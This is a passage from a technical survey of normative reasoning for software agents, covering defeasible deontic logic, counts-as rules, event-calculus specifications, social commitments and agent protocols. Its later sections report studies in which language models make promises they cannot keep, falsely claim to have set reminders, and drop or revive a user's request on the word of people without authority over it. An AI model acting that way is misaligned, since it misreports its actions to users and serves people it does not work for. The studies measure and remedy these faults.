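A chain can have more than two links. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay within 7 days, or else pay with 5% interest, or else pay with 10% interest. If a programmer writes these as three separate rules, a customer who pays the full amount with 10% interest has broken two of them. If the programmer writes them as a single chain, the customer has complied, which Governatori and colleagues regard as the correct legal result.

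Unlike constrained input/output logic, the chain also retains the original obligation. The program derives both the missed duty and the surcharge, and it avoids the pragmatic oddity because each conclusion concerns only one item.

Governatori's 2014 paper calls an agent weakly compliant if it has compensated for every violation, and strongly compliant if it has committed none. The difference matters to an auction house that needs its money on time, because a buyer that pays late every week remains weakly compliant as long as it adds the surcharge. Chains can represent either an acceptable second-best or a punishment, and the notation does not show which the house intended.

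### What the reasoning costs

Maher proved that a program can compute all the consequences of a propositional defeasible theory in time proportional to the number of symbols in it. The algorithm deletes each condition from the rules once it has been proved, and deletes a rule once one of its conditions has failed. No condition or rule can be deleted twice, so the total work stays proportional to the size of the theory. The 2012 paper proves the same linear bound for its version with obligations, permissions and chains. By contrast, cautious inference in default logic, an older formalism for rules with exceptions, is co-NP-hard even in restricted cases, so no fast general method is known.

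Maher attributes the speed partly to a restriction that a conclusion can conflict only with its own negation, which determines in advance where the program must look for conflicts. His implementation also had a large constant factor, because it first translated priorities and defeaters into many simpler rules. The result covers only propositional theories, so a rule about "any buyer" has to be copied out for each buyer. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) reports exponential complexity for a related logic when theories are not propositional.

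Checking a whole business process in advance is harder than judging one completed sale, because each decision point multiplies the possible courses of events. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) shows that deciding whether every run of a process satisfies even a single obligation is coNP-complete when the obligation is in force throughout the run and a logical formula defines its content. Such checks can still be practical, as Governatori's program Regorous took about 40 seconds on a laptop to check a process with 41 tasks and 12 decision points.

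### When norms conflict

The simplest conflict arises when one norm requires an act and another forbids it. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) distinguishes this from a conflict between norms that merely overlap. Suppose an agent must answer the house's questions but must not disclose its client's finances. It can obey both norms unless the house asks what the client can afford.

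Other conflicts depend on facts about the world. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, someone ought to prosecute her father for murder and ought not to dishonour him. These duties conflict only because prosecuting him would dishonour him. A program that looks only for q and not-q will miss the conflict and report both duties as if she could fulfil them together. To reveal the conflict in defeasible logic, whoever writes the rules must already have noticed it and added a rule that derives a duty to dishonour him from the duty to prosecute him.

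A program that finds a conflict between norms needs a reason to prefer one of them. Three of the four usual principles come from law, and the fourth is to state explicitly which norm takes priority. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024) reviews how compliance software uses the three legal principles.

| Principle | Which norm wins | What the program must know |
|---|---|---|
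| Lex superior | the one from the higher authority | who issued each norm, and their rank |
| Lex specialis | the more specific one | which norm covers the narrower case |
| Lex posterior | the later one | when each norm was issued |
| Explicit priority | the one its author ranked higher | a ranking for each conflicting pair |

The program often lacks information about who issued a norm or when. For example, nobody knows who first ruled that one should not eat with one's fingers, or when the exception for asparagus arose, so *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) resolves that conflict by specificity.

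When the information is available, the principles can disagree. García-Camino describes a wire factory that buys copper by auction. One norm allows all suppliers to bid, and another forbids a particular supplier to bid because it missed earlier deliveries. Suppose the factory issued the ban in March and the general permission in June. Under lex specialis the supplier may not bid, because the ban is more specific, but under lex posterior it may, because the permission is later. Lawyers also hold that a later general law does not displace an earlier special one, but this maxim would give the wrong answer if the factory meant the June permission as an amnesty. Some systems apply the principles one after another until no conflict remains, so the result depends on which one the designer put first.

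An explicit priority, as used in defeasible logic, avoids this by recording what the factory meant. A designer can use the legal principles to decide which priorities to enter, but if two principles disagree, the designer must not enter both results. If the ban beats the permission and the permission also beats the ban, the program can prove both that the supplier may bid and that it must not. The logic therefore forbids cycles in the superiority relation.

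If someone forgets to enter a priority between the permission and the ban, each blocks the other and the program derives neither. The banned supplier's bid is then weakly permitted, so software that requires only weak permission will accept it, and no error appears.

### Vague terms, unforeseen cases and labour

Governatori tested the program Regorous on the complaints section of Australia's 2012 consumer protection code for telecommunications. People translated the section's roughly 100 clauses and 120 defined terms by hand into 176 rules containing 223 basic propositions, with only 7 priorities between rules. The company that took part had no formal description of its procedures, so its staff and the researchers had to write one and label each task with its effects. Regorous found breaches of the new code that the company's analysts had not known about. But the test covered only one section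 of the code, and every amendment requires more work of the same kind, unless software such as a language model can take over some of the translation.

Translating a norm into formal logic does not remove its vagueness. The same code requires companies to resolve complaints in an "objective, efficient and fair manner". A programmer can turn this into a proposition called "fair" and an obligation to make it true, and the proof procedure will handle it as easily as any other. Someone still has to tell the program whether a given complaint was resolved fairly, which is what the company and the customer are likely to dispute.

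Unforeseen cases cause a different problem. If an expert discovers an hour before noon that the lot is a forgery, r1 still applies and no rule opposes it, so the program will require payment and then add the surcharge. Adding an exception takes one line and leaves r1 unchanged, which is an advantage over a rule that has to list all its exceptions. But unless someone adds that line before noon, the program will treat a buyer who withholds payment because of the forgery the same as one who never meant to pay.

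## Counts-as rules and institutional power

According to the record for rule 1, the duty to pay takes effect when "the auctioneer announces the sale". But a program can observe only a message containing the word "sold", which any agent connected to the auction can send. To hold a buyer to rule 1, the auction house needs another rule that determines whose message counts as a sale, and when.

### Searle's formula

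In 1969 the philosopher John Searle gave such rules what became their standard form, "X counts as Y in context C". In the auction, X is a message reading "bid 50", Y is a binding bid of 50 euros, and C is the condition that the sender is a registered buyer and the round is open.

Searle contrasted these constitutive rules with regulative rules, which govern behaviour that could exist without them. Agents could send each other money without rule 1, but they could not bid without a rule that defined bidding. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin, quoted in Davide Grossi and Andrew Jones's survey *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*, added that an act that fails to meet a constitutive rule is void rather than an offence. A late bid therefore buys nothing and incurs no penalty like the surcharge for late payment.

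The legal philosopher Alf Ross asked in 1957 what purpose terms like "sold" or "ownership" serve. He invented a tribe in which anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross argued that the word refers to nothing and that the tribe could simply say that anyone who eats the chief's food must undergo the ceremony. But such words can greatly reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose a buyer can win an auction lot in four ways (by live bid, absentee bid, fixed-price purchase or private offer) and each has the same five legal consequences. Connecting every way of winning to every consequence takes 20 rules. If each way of winning counts as a sale, and a sale has the five consequences, nine rules are enough. A fifth way of winning then adds one rule instead of five.

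### Jones and Sergot's logic

Jones and Sergot published the first formal logic of counts-as in 1996. They wrote A ⇒c B for "A counts as B in institution c", and DcA for "it is a constraint of institution c that A". The operator Dc obeys axioms K and D, like the obligation operator of standard deontic logic. Two further principles connect it to counts-as:

- (A ⇒c B) → Dc(A → B). If A counts as B, the institution is committed to "if A, then B".
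- (A ⇒c B) → (A → DcA). If A counts as something in the institution and A happens, the institution recognises that it has happened.

Let h be the auction house, a "the auctioneer announces that lot 7 is sold" and s "lot 7 is sold". The software can then reason as follows:

1. a ⇒h s (a rule of the house)
2. a (a fact)
3. Dh a (from 1 and 2, by the second principle)
4. Dh(a → s) (from 1, by the first principle)
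5. Dh s (from 3 and 4, by K)

The lot is therefore sold as far as the house is concerned. A court might not recognise the sale, and the logic can represent this without contradiction because the court has its own D operator.

Jones and Sergot treated institutional power as a special case of counts-as. An agent has the power to create an institutional fact if some act of that agent counts, under the institution's rules, as creating it. The rule in line 1 gives the auctioneer the power to sell lot 7.

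In this logic, if A counts as B, it does not follow that A together with some further fact also counts as B. Suppose it did follow, and a bidder tricks the auctioneer into announcing a sale. Whenever the bidder makes the auctioneer announce a sale, the auctioneer announces it, so the bidder's trick would itself count as a sale, and the bidder would have the power to sell the auction house's lots. Jones and Sergot made the same point about weddings. Someone who pressures an official into performing the ceremony may get the couple married, but that does not give them the power to marry people.

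### Able, empowered, permitted

Power differs from permission and from what Sergot calls the "can" of practical possibility. The logician David Makinson illustrated the first difference with a priest whose church forbids marrying a couple of different religions unless they promise to bring up their children in the faith. If the priest marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, although the church may punish the priest. Jones and Sergot added that a priest who is too ill to perform the ceremony still has the power to marry people.

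The same thing can happen in the auction. Suppose a company registers a software agent as its seller and forbids it to accept less than 100 euros for a lot. If the agent accepts 80, it disobeys the company, but the sale is valid because the house's rules give registered sellers the power to sell at any price. If every private instruction limited an agent's power, no buyer could rely on a sale without first finding out what the seller had told its agent.

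Artikis and Sergot use NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods online, to show that either power or permission can exist without the other. In one version of their rules, a merchant has the power to send any consumer a price quote but is permitted to send each consumer only ten unsolicited quotes. The eleventh is still valid, so the consumer can accept it and create a contract, but the merchant is fined. In a stricter version, a quote is valid only if the consumer requested it. The merchant may still send an unsolicited quote, but it counts only as an advertisement, which the consumer cannot accept.

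A bidder may have both the power and the permission to bid but temporarily lack the ability to send the message, as Artikis, Pitt and Sergot (2002) point out in *Animated Specifications of Computational Societies*. Conversely, an outsider can send the message "sold" but has no power to sell anything.

Taking away a power can also be a sanction. A fine works only if the merchant has money, so in NetBill a merchant that has sent one consumer 100 unsolicited quotes loses the power to make quotes. It can still send messages, but no consumer can turn them into contracts.

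Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that most computer systems treat permission to do something as the same as the power to do it. Their examples are user privileges in MySQL databases, "permit" decisions in the access-control language XACML and "allow" directives in Apache web servers. An administrator can use these settings to make a command work or fail, but they give no way to record that a user should not use a command that works.

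Treating whatever a system enables as permitted becomes a problem when a violation is visible only in hindsight. Sileno and colleagues give the example of digital markets, where software checks transactions in advance but people usually recognise a fraudulent scheme only afterwards, partly because some of it may take place outside the system. The software enabled each transaction, so on this view the market allowed the fraud.

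### Classification and constitution

Jones and Sergot started from the inferences that seemed right for counts-as statements. Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008), in *The many faces of counts-as*, started from what the statements mean, and took them to be forms of classification. They distinguished three readings of "X counts as Y in context C", each stronger than the one before:

- **Classification:** every X in context C is a Y.
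- **Proper classification:** every X in context C is a Y, and this is not true everywhere. "A bid of 50 is a bid" fails the test because it holds in any context.
- **Constitution:** in addition, the statement is one of the rules that define context C.

Suppose the auction house has one rule that a certain message counts as a bid and another that a bid counts as an offer to buy. Together they classify the message as an offer to buy, but this classification is not itself a constitutive rule, because it is not on the house's list. The classification is enough to settle a dispute about whether a particular message was an offer. To stop messages of this kind from being offers, the house has to find the constitutive rules behind the classification and change one of them.

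The accounts also differ in the inferences they allow, as the survey by Grossi and Jones sets out:

| Inference | Classification | Proper classification | Jones and Sergot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X counts as X | yes | no | no |
| If X counts as Y, then X together with Z counts as Y | yes | no | no |
| If X counts as Y and Y counts as Z, then X counts as Z | yes | no | yes |

All three fail for proper classification because each can lead from a genuine house rule to a truism. For example, adding "and the message is a bid" to the condition of the bidding rule produces "a message that is a bid counts as a bid".

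The classification reading allows the inference that Jones and Sergot wanted to avoid, so an announcement is still a sale even if a bidder obtained it by trickery. This result is reasonable in itself, as it is in their example, where the couple are still married. It is a problem only if the designer also uses counts-as to define power, because the bidder would then have the power to sell. A designer who adopts this reading therefore needs a separate definition of power.

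The house might instead want the trick to void the sale. Under classification, it would have to write that exception into the rule itself. Grossi and Jones describe an alternative by Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, who treat counts-as rules as defeasible. In a wedding example adapted from their work, one rule makes the officer's declaration count as a marriage, and a stronger rule defeats it if the couple threatened to kill the officer.

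### Running the rules

These logics cover what follows from a rule at a single moment. An auction also needs software that keeps track of powers and obligations as they come and go. Artikis and Sergot use the event calculus, a formalism that Robert Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world by fluents, which are properties whose values can change over time, and has four main predicates:

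- happens(Act, T): Act occurs at time T.
- initiates(Act, F = V, T): if Act occurs at T, fluent F starts to have the value V.
- terminates(Act, F = V, T): if Act occurs at T, F stops having the value V.
- holdsAt(F = V, T): F has the value V at time T.

A fluent has a value at time T if it was given that value by an earlier act, or had it from the start, and no act has ended it since. A fifth predicate, `initially`, records the starting values. The program therefore needs no extra rule to conclude that a contract signed on Monday still exists on Tuesday.

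The NetBill specification has four layers: what agents are physically able to do, what they have the power to do, what they may or must do, and what sanctions follow if they break the rules. An act is valid if the agent has the power to perform it at that moment. Here are three of the rules in simplified form, where M is a merchant, C a consumer, G the goods and P the price, and the arrow means "if":

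```
n1: initiates(present_quote(M,C,G,P), quote(M,C,G,P) = T+10, T) ←
        holdsAt(pow(M, present_quote(M,C,G,P)) = true, T)

n2: holdsAt(pow(C, accept_quote(C,M,G,P)) = true, T) ←
        holdsAt(consumer(C) = true, T),
        holdsAt(merchant(M) = true, T),
        holdsAt(quote(M,C,G,P) = Expiry, T),
        Expiry ≥ T

n3: initiates(accept_quote(C,M,G,P), obl(C, pay(G,P)) = true, T) ←
        holdsAt(pow(C, accept_quote(C,M,G,P)) = true, T)
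```

Under n1, a valid quote expires after ten time units. Under n2, a consumer has the power to accept it until then. Under n3, a consumer that accepts with this power must pay.

Artikis and Sergot ran their full specification on a sample history. In part of it, a merchant called ag1 sells a book to an agent called ag3:

- **Time 15:** ag1 quotes ag3 a price of 23. The quote is valid and expires at time 25, so from time 16 ag3 has the power to accept it.
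- **Time 22:** ag3 accepts. This creates a contract and an obligation to pay 23. But a further rule forbids consumers to accept quotes they cannot afford, and ag3 does not have the money, so the program records a violation.
- **Time 25:** ag3 tries to resign as a consumer. The attempt fails, because an agent with an outstanding obligation has no power to resign.
- **Time 28:** ag3 sends a payment of 13. This is less than 23, so the obligation remains.
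- **Time 32:** The deadline passes. For missing it, ag3 would normally face a temporary suspension, but because it also broke the rule at time 22, it loses the consumer role altogether.

The acceptance at time 22 was valid but forbidden. If the designers had made it void, ag1 would not have had a customer who failed to pay. They chose instead to let the contract stand and to ignore the violation if the consumer pays in full, so a consumer who finds the money before the deadline can still complete the purchase.

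Later in the same run, ag3 offers another consumer some music at time 34, and the consumer accepts at time 48. By then the quote has expired, so no contract forms and nobody owes anything.

An agent or its designer can query the program at any point to find out who has which powers, permissions and obligations. But the implementation cannot plan ahead or prove general properties of the rules, such as that no agent can escape a debt by resigning.

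### Deciding what a message is

The program receives events that already have names, such as accept_quote(ag3, ag1, bookA, 23). Artikis and Sergot distinguish accepting a quote from sending the message that signals acceptance, but for convenience they use one name for both. Other software must therefore identify which messages are acceptances before the event calculus can process them. In Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", this means checking whether a real message satisfies X.

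It is easy to tell what a message counts as when agents choose from a fixed list of message types and fill in the price, as they do in electronic institutions, where software checks every message. It is much harder with free text. If a consumer writes "23 is fine if it arrives by Friday", that could be an acceptance, in which case the consumer owes 23, or a counter-offer, in which case it owes nothing. The event calculus can be used to derive the consequences of either reading correctly, but not to choose between them.

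The house could have a language model label each message and adopt the rule that whatever the model labels a bid counts as a bid. Everyone could then check from the label whether a message satisfies X, but the model's mistakes would become binding bids. It would be safer to let agents negotiate in free text and require a typed confirmation before anything counts as a bid. Human institutions often do something similar, such as requiring a set form of words at a wedding.

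At time 24 in the NetBill run, ag1 delivers the book by sending a file whose contents appear in the log as "1100101". The message type shows that ag1 is delivering something under the name of the book, but not that the file contains it. NetBill leaves that judgement to a trusted intermediary, which may cancel the transaction if the goods are not of the agreed quality. Artikis and Sergot do not specify how the intermediary would assess the goods.

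## Social commitments and the meaning of agents' messages

Suppose the software has established that a message from the buyer is a promise to pay 50 euros by noon. It must still determine what follows from the promise. On one view, the buyer is reporting a state of mind, namely the intention to pay. On another, the buyer now owes the house 50 euros, whatever it intends. The first view became an industry standard, but many researchers now prefer the second.

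### Messages defined by beliefs and intentions

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, wrote standards for communication between agents. In its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defined 22 types of message by what the sender must believe and what it wants to achieve. The basic type is `inform`, with which agent i tells agent j that φ is true:

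- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. The rest of the precondition means that i does not think j already has a view, firm or uncertain, on whether φ is true. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ.

FIPA defined many of its other message types in terms of `inform`. To `agree` is to inform the receiver that the sender intends to do something once a condition holds. To `accept-proposal` is to inform the receiver that the sender intends the receiver to do something once a condition holds. So when the buyer agrees to pay, it only reports an intention, and the definition does not oblige it to pay the house.

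Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents built in different ways. If the buyer agrees to pay and then doesn't, the house cannot tell whether it lied about its intention, which breaks the standard, or changed its mind, which doesn't. Reading the buyer's code might not help, since few programs keep a list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with the same list can behave differently.

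The definitions also fit commerce badly. FIPA assumed that senders are sincere, and its specification excluded cases where an agent might not want to be, such as when protecting confidential information. Yet bidders routinely hide what they are willing to pay. The precondition also rules out some harmless messages. For example, a buyer that ends a negotiation by repeating the agreed price violates the precondition, because the buyer believes the seller already knows the price.

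*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013) reports that JADE, a Java framework for building agents, adopted FIPA's message types but did not implement their definitions. The paper's nine contributors agreed that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable for open systems and that the meaning of messages there should rest on public, social facts. Most of them had worked on such alternatives, so their agreement is not surprising.

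Jamal Bentahar and Munindar Singh disagreed about what role beliefs and intentions should still have in agent communication. Bentahar argued that a theory of communication must also cover what an agent chooses to say, when and to whom, and that beliefs, desires and intentions still help with this. For example, a buyer cannot decide on a bid without estimating what the lot is worth and what its rivals will do. Singh replied that such reasoning should stay separate from the definition of the language, since confusing the two had caused FIPA's problems. A designer can follow both by using beliefs and intentions to build the buyer and public facts to judge its messages.

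### Commitments and their operations

The public fact that Singh and others proposed is the social commitment, written

C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

It means that the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the content if the condition comes true. A bid of 50 euros for lot 7 might create this commitment:

C(buyer, house, lot 7 sold to the buyer at 50, 50 euros paid by noon)

Whether a message creates a commitment depends on the institution's counts-as rules. A price quote is a firm offer in a typical shop, but on a stock exchange it may be only a report of the last trade. For this reason, Singh argues that each community should define its own messages instead of using a universal list like FIPA's.

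A commitment differs from an obligation such as rule 1 in two ways. It arises only through communication, and it names the agent to whom something is owed. That agent can waive the debt. Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists seven operations on commitments, which different agents usually perform:

| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create | debtor | the commitment begins |
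| Detach | whoever makes the condition true | the debtor owes the content unconditionally |
| Discharge | debtor | the content is true and the commitment is satisfied |
| Cancel | debtor | the debtor withdraws |
| Release | creditor | the debtor no longer owes anything |
| Delegate | debtor | another agent becomes the debtor |
| Assign | creditor | another agent becomes the creditor |

The buyer creates the commitment by bidding. If another agent outbids the buyer, the condition can no longer come true and the commitment expires. If the auctioneer instead sells the buyer the lot, the sale detaches the commitment and the buyer owes 50 euros. The buyer can then delegate the payment to its company's finance agent, which has agreed to handle it, but in Singh's account the buyer remains ultimately responsible. The house, which was selling the lot for a collector, can assign its claim to the collector's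 agent. If the finance agent pays the collector by noon, it discharges the commitment.

Suppose an expert discovers at eleven that the lot is a forgery. The collector can release the buyer, but the house no longer can, because it has assigned its claim. A commitment lets the creditor deal with the unforeseen case by waiving the debt, whereas in defeasible logic somebody had to write an exception for forgeries before noon.

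The buyer might also cancel on its own initiative. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* gives a life cycle in which cancelling a commitment before its condition comes true ends it, whereas cancelling afterwards violates it. A bidder could therefore withdraw a bid before the sale, unless the house had a stricter rule, but would be in breach if it withdrew afterwards.

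Frank Dignum objected that commitments only move FIPA's problem elsewhere, because a buyer's public commitment doesn't determine what the buyer will do. Amit Chopra answered that a commitment is supposed to record what the creditor may expect, not determine what the buyer does. An institution needs that record before it can punish an agent for not meeting that expectation.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that commitments are enough. They asked whether negotiation and voting also require institutional power, and pointed out that a statement of fact is not much like a promise. When an auction house states that a painting is 200 years old, this ought to be true, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. Singh prefers to treat a statement as another kind of commitment, in which the speaker vouches for a claim.

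### Protocols without a fixed order

Designers have traditionally specified a protocol as a sequence of messages, such as request, payment and shipment. A seller that trusts a regular customer and ships before receiving payment breaks such a protocol, even though nobody is worse off.

In *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution* (2002), Pınar Yolum and Singh used a version of the event calculus to define each action in a protocol as an operation on commitments. Suppose the seller is committed to ship if the buyer pays, and the buyer to pay if the seller ships. If the buyer pays first, the payment detaches the seller's commitment and the seller must ship, just as the buyer must pay if the seller ships first. Both orders end with no open commitments, which is Yolum's test of compliance.

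*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) shows how many different sequences of messages such a purchase can follow. Its protocol specifies only what information an agent needs before it can send a message. The buyer can pay at any time after sending a request, and the seller can ship as soon as it knows the order number and the item. The paper's checking tool finds 12 complete sequences of sending and receiving. In some of them, the payment arrives before the request, and the seller can still ship because the payment also contains the order number and the item.

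This flexibility has drawbacks. When messages cross in transit, the buyer may conclude that the seller is committed to deliver while the seller concludes that it is not. Chopra and Singh have redefined the operations to prevent such disagreements. Dignum warned that flexible protocols need more complex definitions and more computation, which he thought worthwhile in open, changing systems but not everywhere. Bentahar added that an agent with no open commitments hasn't necessarily behaved properly, because it may have settled its commitments by unauthorised means or broken a rule it never committed to.

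To apply the test at all, someone must know which commitments are open. Chopra and Singh, in *Custard*, describe a language for working this out from the events in a database or log. In its notation, the buyer's commitment looks roughly like this:

```
commitment PaymentCom buyer to house
  create     Bid
  detach     Sold
  discharge  Paid [ , Sold + 1]
```

The last line requires payment within one day of the sale. Custard's compiler turns each commitment into a set of database queries, one for each stage of its life. The query for violations returns every sale more than a day old that was not paid for on time, so no agent has to report the breach. Even simple specifications produce queries about ten times their length, which programmers would otherwise have to write by hand.

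Custard can also make one norm depend on violations of another. In an example about health records, a company that stores patients' data prohibits other firms from passing it on, and commits to declaring a firm "out of compliance" if it breaks this prohibition more than twice in a year. But the queries search only the log, so they would miss a firm that forwards records by an unlogged route.

### Promises that agents cannot keep

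Language-model agents make promises in ordinary conversation, often without any software to record them. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow may not run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. They distinguish three causes:

- The agent lacks the ability, as when it promises an email but has no email tool.
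- The agent will not be running at the promised time and cannot schedule anything.
- The promise depends on someone else, such as a colleague who will call back, and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

Unlike ordinary broken promises, these are detectable as soon as the agent makes them, by comparing the reply with the agent's configuration.

Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests to do something later to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They used five setups: one without tools, one with basic tools such as a clock, and three that each added either a scheduler, a memory or a ticketing system to the basic tools. They counted a reply as a failure if it contained an empty promise, claimed an action that had not happened, or promised something feasible without calling the necessary tool.

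With no tools and no information about their runtime, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something, such as setting a reminder, in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it declined such requests.

The small models' failure rate depends on the requests and on the automated checker. Tang and colleagues wrote just over half of the requests from templates, and the models failed on 51.7% of these but 26.2% of those taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands. The checker tended to flag too many replies compared with human annotators, but if the annotators were right in every such case, the overall rate would still be at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate is less certain because the model was also the judge, including of its own replies.

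A scheduler reduced the small models' failures to 14.8%, but some promises remained without a tool call behind them. After excluding replies that were really asking the user for details, Tang and colleagues found no call behind 7.6% of the promises that needed one. They also tested three remedies. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals with a scheduler |
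|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model what its runtime can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to call the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The third remedy does best on both counts, but it only makes the reply honest. The rewriting step never calls the scheduler, so a user who wanted a reminder still doesn't get one.

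### Who may release a promise

Even a feasible promise raises a different problem when several people can write to the same agent. Suppose an assistant has promised Alice to book a room when the agenda is final, and a colleague tells the assistant not to bother. If the promise is a commitment with Alice as creditor, the colleague cannot release the assistant from it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models follow this rule.

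They say that people have "standing" over a promise if they are the creditor, someone the creditor has named to decide, or someone the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone does not give standing. The policy clause follows Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999), which lets the context that governs a commitment release the debtor, as the creditor can.

Each episode takes place in a simulated workplace chat. The assistant makes its promise in fixed words, and in most episodes someone later tries to cancel it. Wei and colleagues built 15 situations that differ in who intervenes (Alice, her delegate, a colleague, her manager or a bot) and how. The intervention might be an outright cancellation, a hint, a report that Alice no longer needs the room, or a claim that booking it is impossible. In one situation, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to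 go ahead. Wei and colleagues ran each situation with and without a written policy, with both a short and a long delay, and for eight kinds of promise in three wordings. This makes 1,440 episodes, and their results use 1,080 of them.

Under the one-paragraph policy, only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it. A manager has no such authority by default, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. Without a policy, there is no single answer to whether a manager may cancel a subordinate's request, so Wei and colleagues excluded the manager's own cancellations from most scores in that condition.

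They counted two errors separately: dropping a promise because the wrong person said to, and acting on a promise that had been released. An assistant that never drops a promise avoids the first error, and one that always drops it avoids the second, so neither count alone would show whether a model tracks who has standing to release a promise. The table gives percentages without the policy, then with it. Accuracy has a third figure, with a ledger added.

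| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise on the word of someone without standing | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 32 → 44 → 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 36 → 59 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 25 → 35 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 35 → 63 → 73 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 29 → 49 → 83 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 50 → 81 |

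Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly failed to drop the promise after Alice cancelled it. They typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later, when the agenda was final. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol acted on cancellations, but accepted them from almost anyone. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89% of the time when a colleague cancelled outright, and gpt-6.1-sol did so 83% of the time. For the manager, the figures were 97% and 100%. Llama's results are harder to interpret, because it also dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled.

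The policy largely corrected the larger models, which began to check with Alice. It did little for small models that had lost track of the cancellation, and gpt-6-luna carried out released promises more often with the policy than without it. Without the policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who revived a request that Alice had cancelled in at least 67% of runs, and only gpt-6.1-sol usually refused.

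To find the cause of each error, Wei and colleagues supplied the missing information. When they showed the models a list of open promises and the person owed each one, fewer models obeyed the wrong person. But the share of runs in which Gemma carried out a released promise rose from 53% to 74%, because the list still described the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When they also recorded releases in the list, the share fell to 32%. In terms of the commitment life cycle, the list must include a commitment's current state as well as its creditor.

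A deployed agent has no researcher to maintain such a list, so in another test five of the models kept their own. Each model could record whom a promise was owed to and whether it was open, released, done or on hold, and it saw this ledger after every message. With the ledger alone, every model but Llama almost stopped carrying out released promises. However, the models also recorded many cancellations as valid releases even though they came from people without standing to cancel. gpt-6-luna did this in 42% of such cases, but never when it also had the policy. Its strict accuracy rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which is within the margin of error.

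The chats were scripted and in English, and most models ran with their reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on helped two small models remember cancellations better, but also made them obey the wrong people more often. This fits the main result that a model needs both the state of the commitment and the rule about who may change it. Moving the ledger from the model into ordinary software would make the state more reliable, but something would still have to recognise a release in a casual chat message.

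### What MCP and A2A leave undefined

The protocols that now connect language-model agents do little of this work. Two of the most widely used are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same group of cooperating agents with each protocol.

MCP defines how a program offers a model tools to call, data to read and reusable prompts. For example, it specifies the form of a call to a tool named `place_bid`, but the tool's provider decides whether the call binds the buyer. Predoaia and colleagues had to write their own code to track conversations and unfinished work.

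A2A comes closer to representing commitments. An agent can answer a request with a "task", which has an identifier and a state such as completed, failed, rejected, cancelled or waiting for input. These states track the progress of work, but not who owes it to whom. A task may be cancelled because the client no longer wanted it, which would release the agent from a commitment, or because the agent abandoned it, which could breach one. Predoaia and colleagues found that A2A handled long exchanges better than MCP but took much more effort to implement.

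*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found the same gap. Most deliver messages and check their format well but do little to establish that both sides understand a message the same way. Developers handle that in prompts and custom code instead, so agents from different developers may follow different conventions. FIPA gave its messages precise meanings that nobody could check, whereas MCP and A2A mostly leave the meaning to the applications.

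*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) provides a commitment layer for language-model agents, although not on top of MCP or A2A. It is a language for agents that diagnose faults in industrial machinery. The agents exchange queries on a shared database of parts, faults and repairs, and each of the seven message types creates a commitment. For instance, an agent that accepts a request commits to returning the result or an error. An agent that reports a result commits to the claim that the result is in the database, which the receiver can check by running the query again.

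In tests on 500 synthetic scenarios and 21 real maintenance cases, the system used 73% fewer tokens between agents and was 34% more accurate than systems that communicate in free text. Because Ben Khaled and Monticolo replaced free text with database queries at the same time, these figures do not show how much the commitments contributed. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence of the commitments' effect because they tested their ledger with and without the policy. However, the ledger belongs to a single agent, and other agents cannot inspect it. Checking is easy in G2CP because all the agents share a database, but a seller cannot query a database to verify a buyer's promise to pay tomorrow.

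## Electronic institutions

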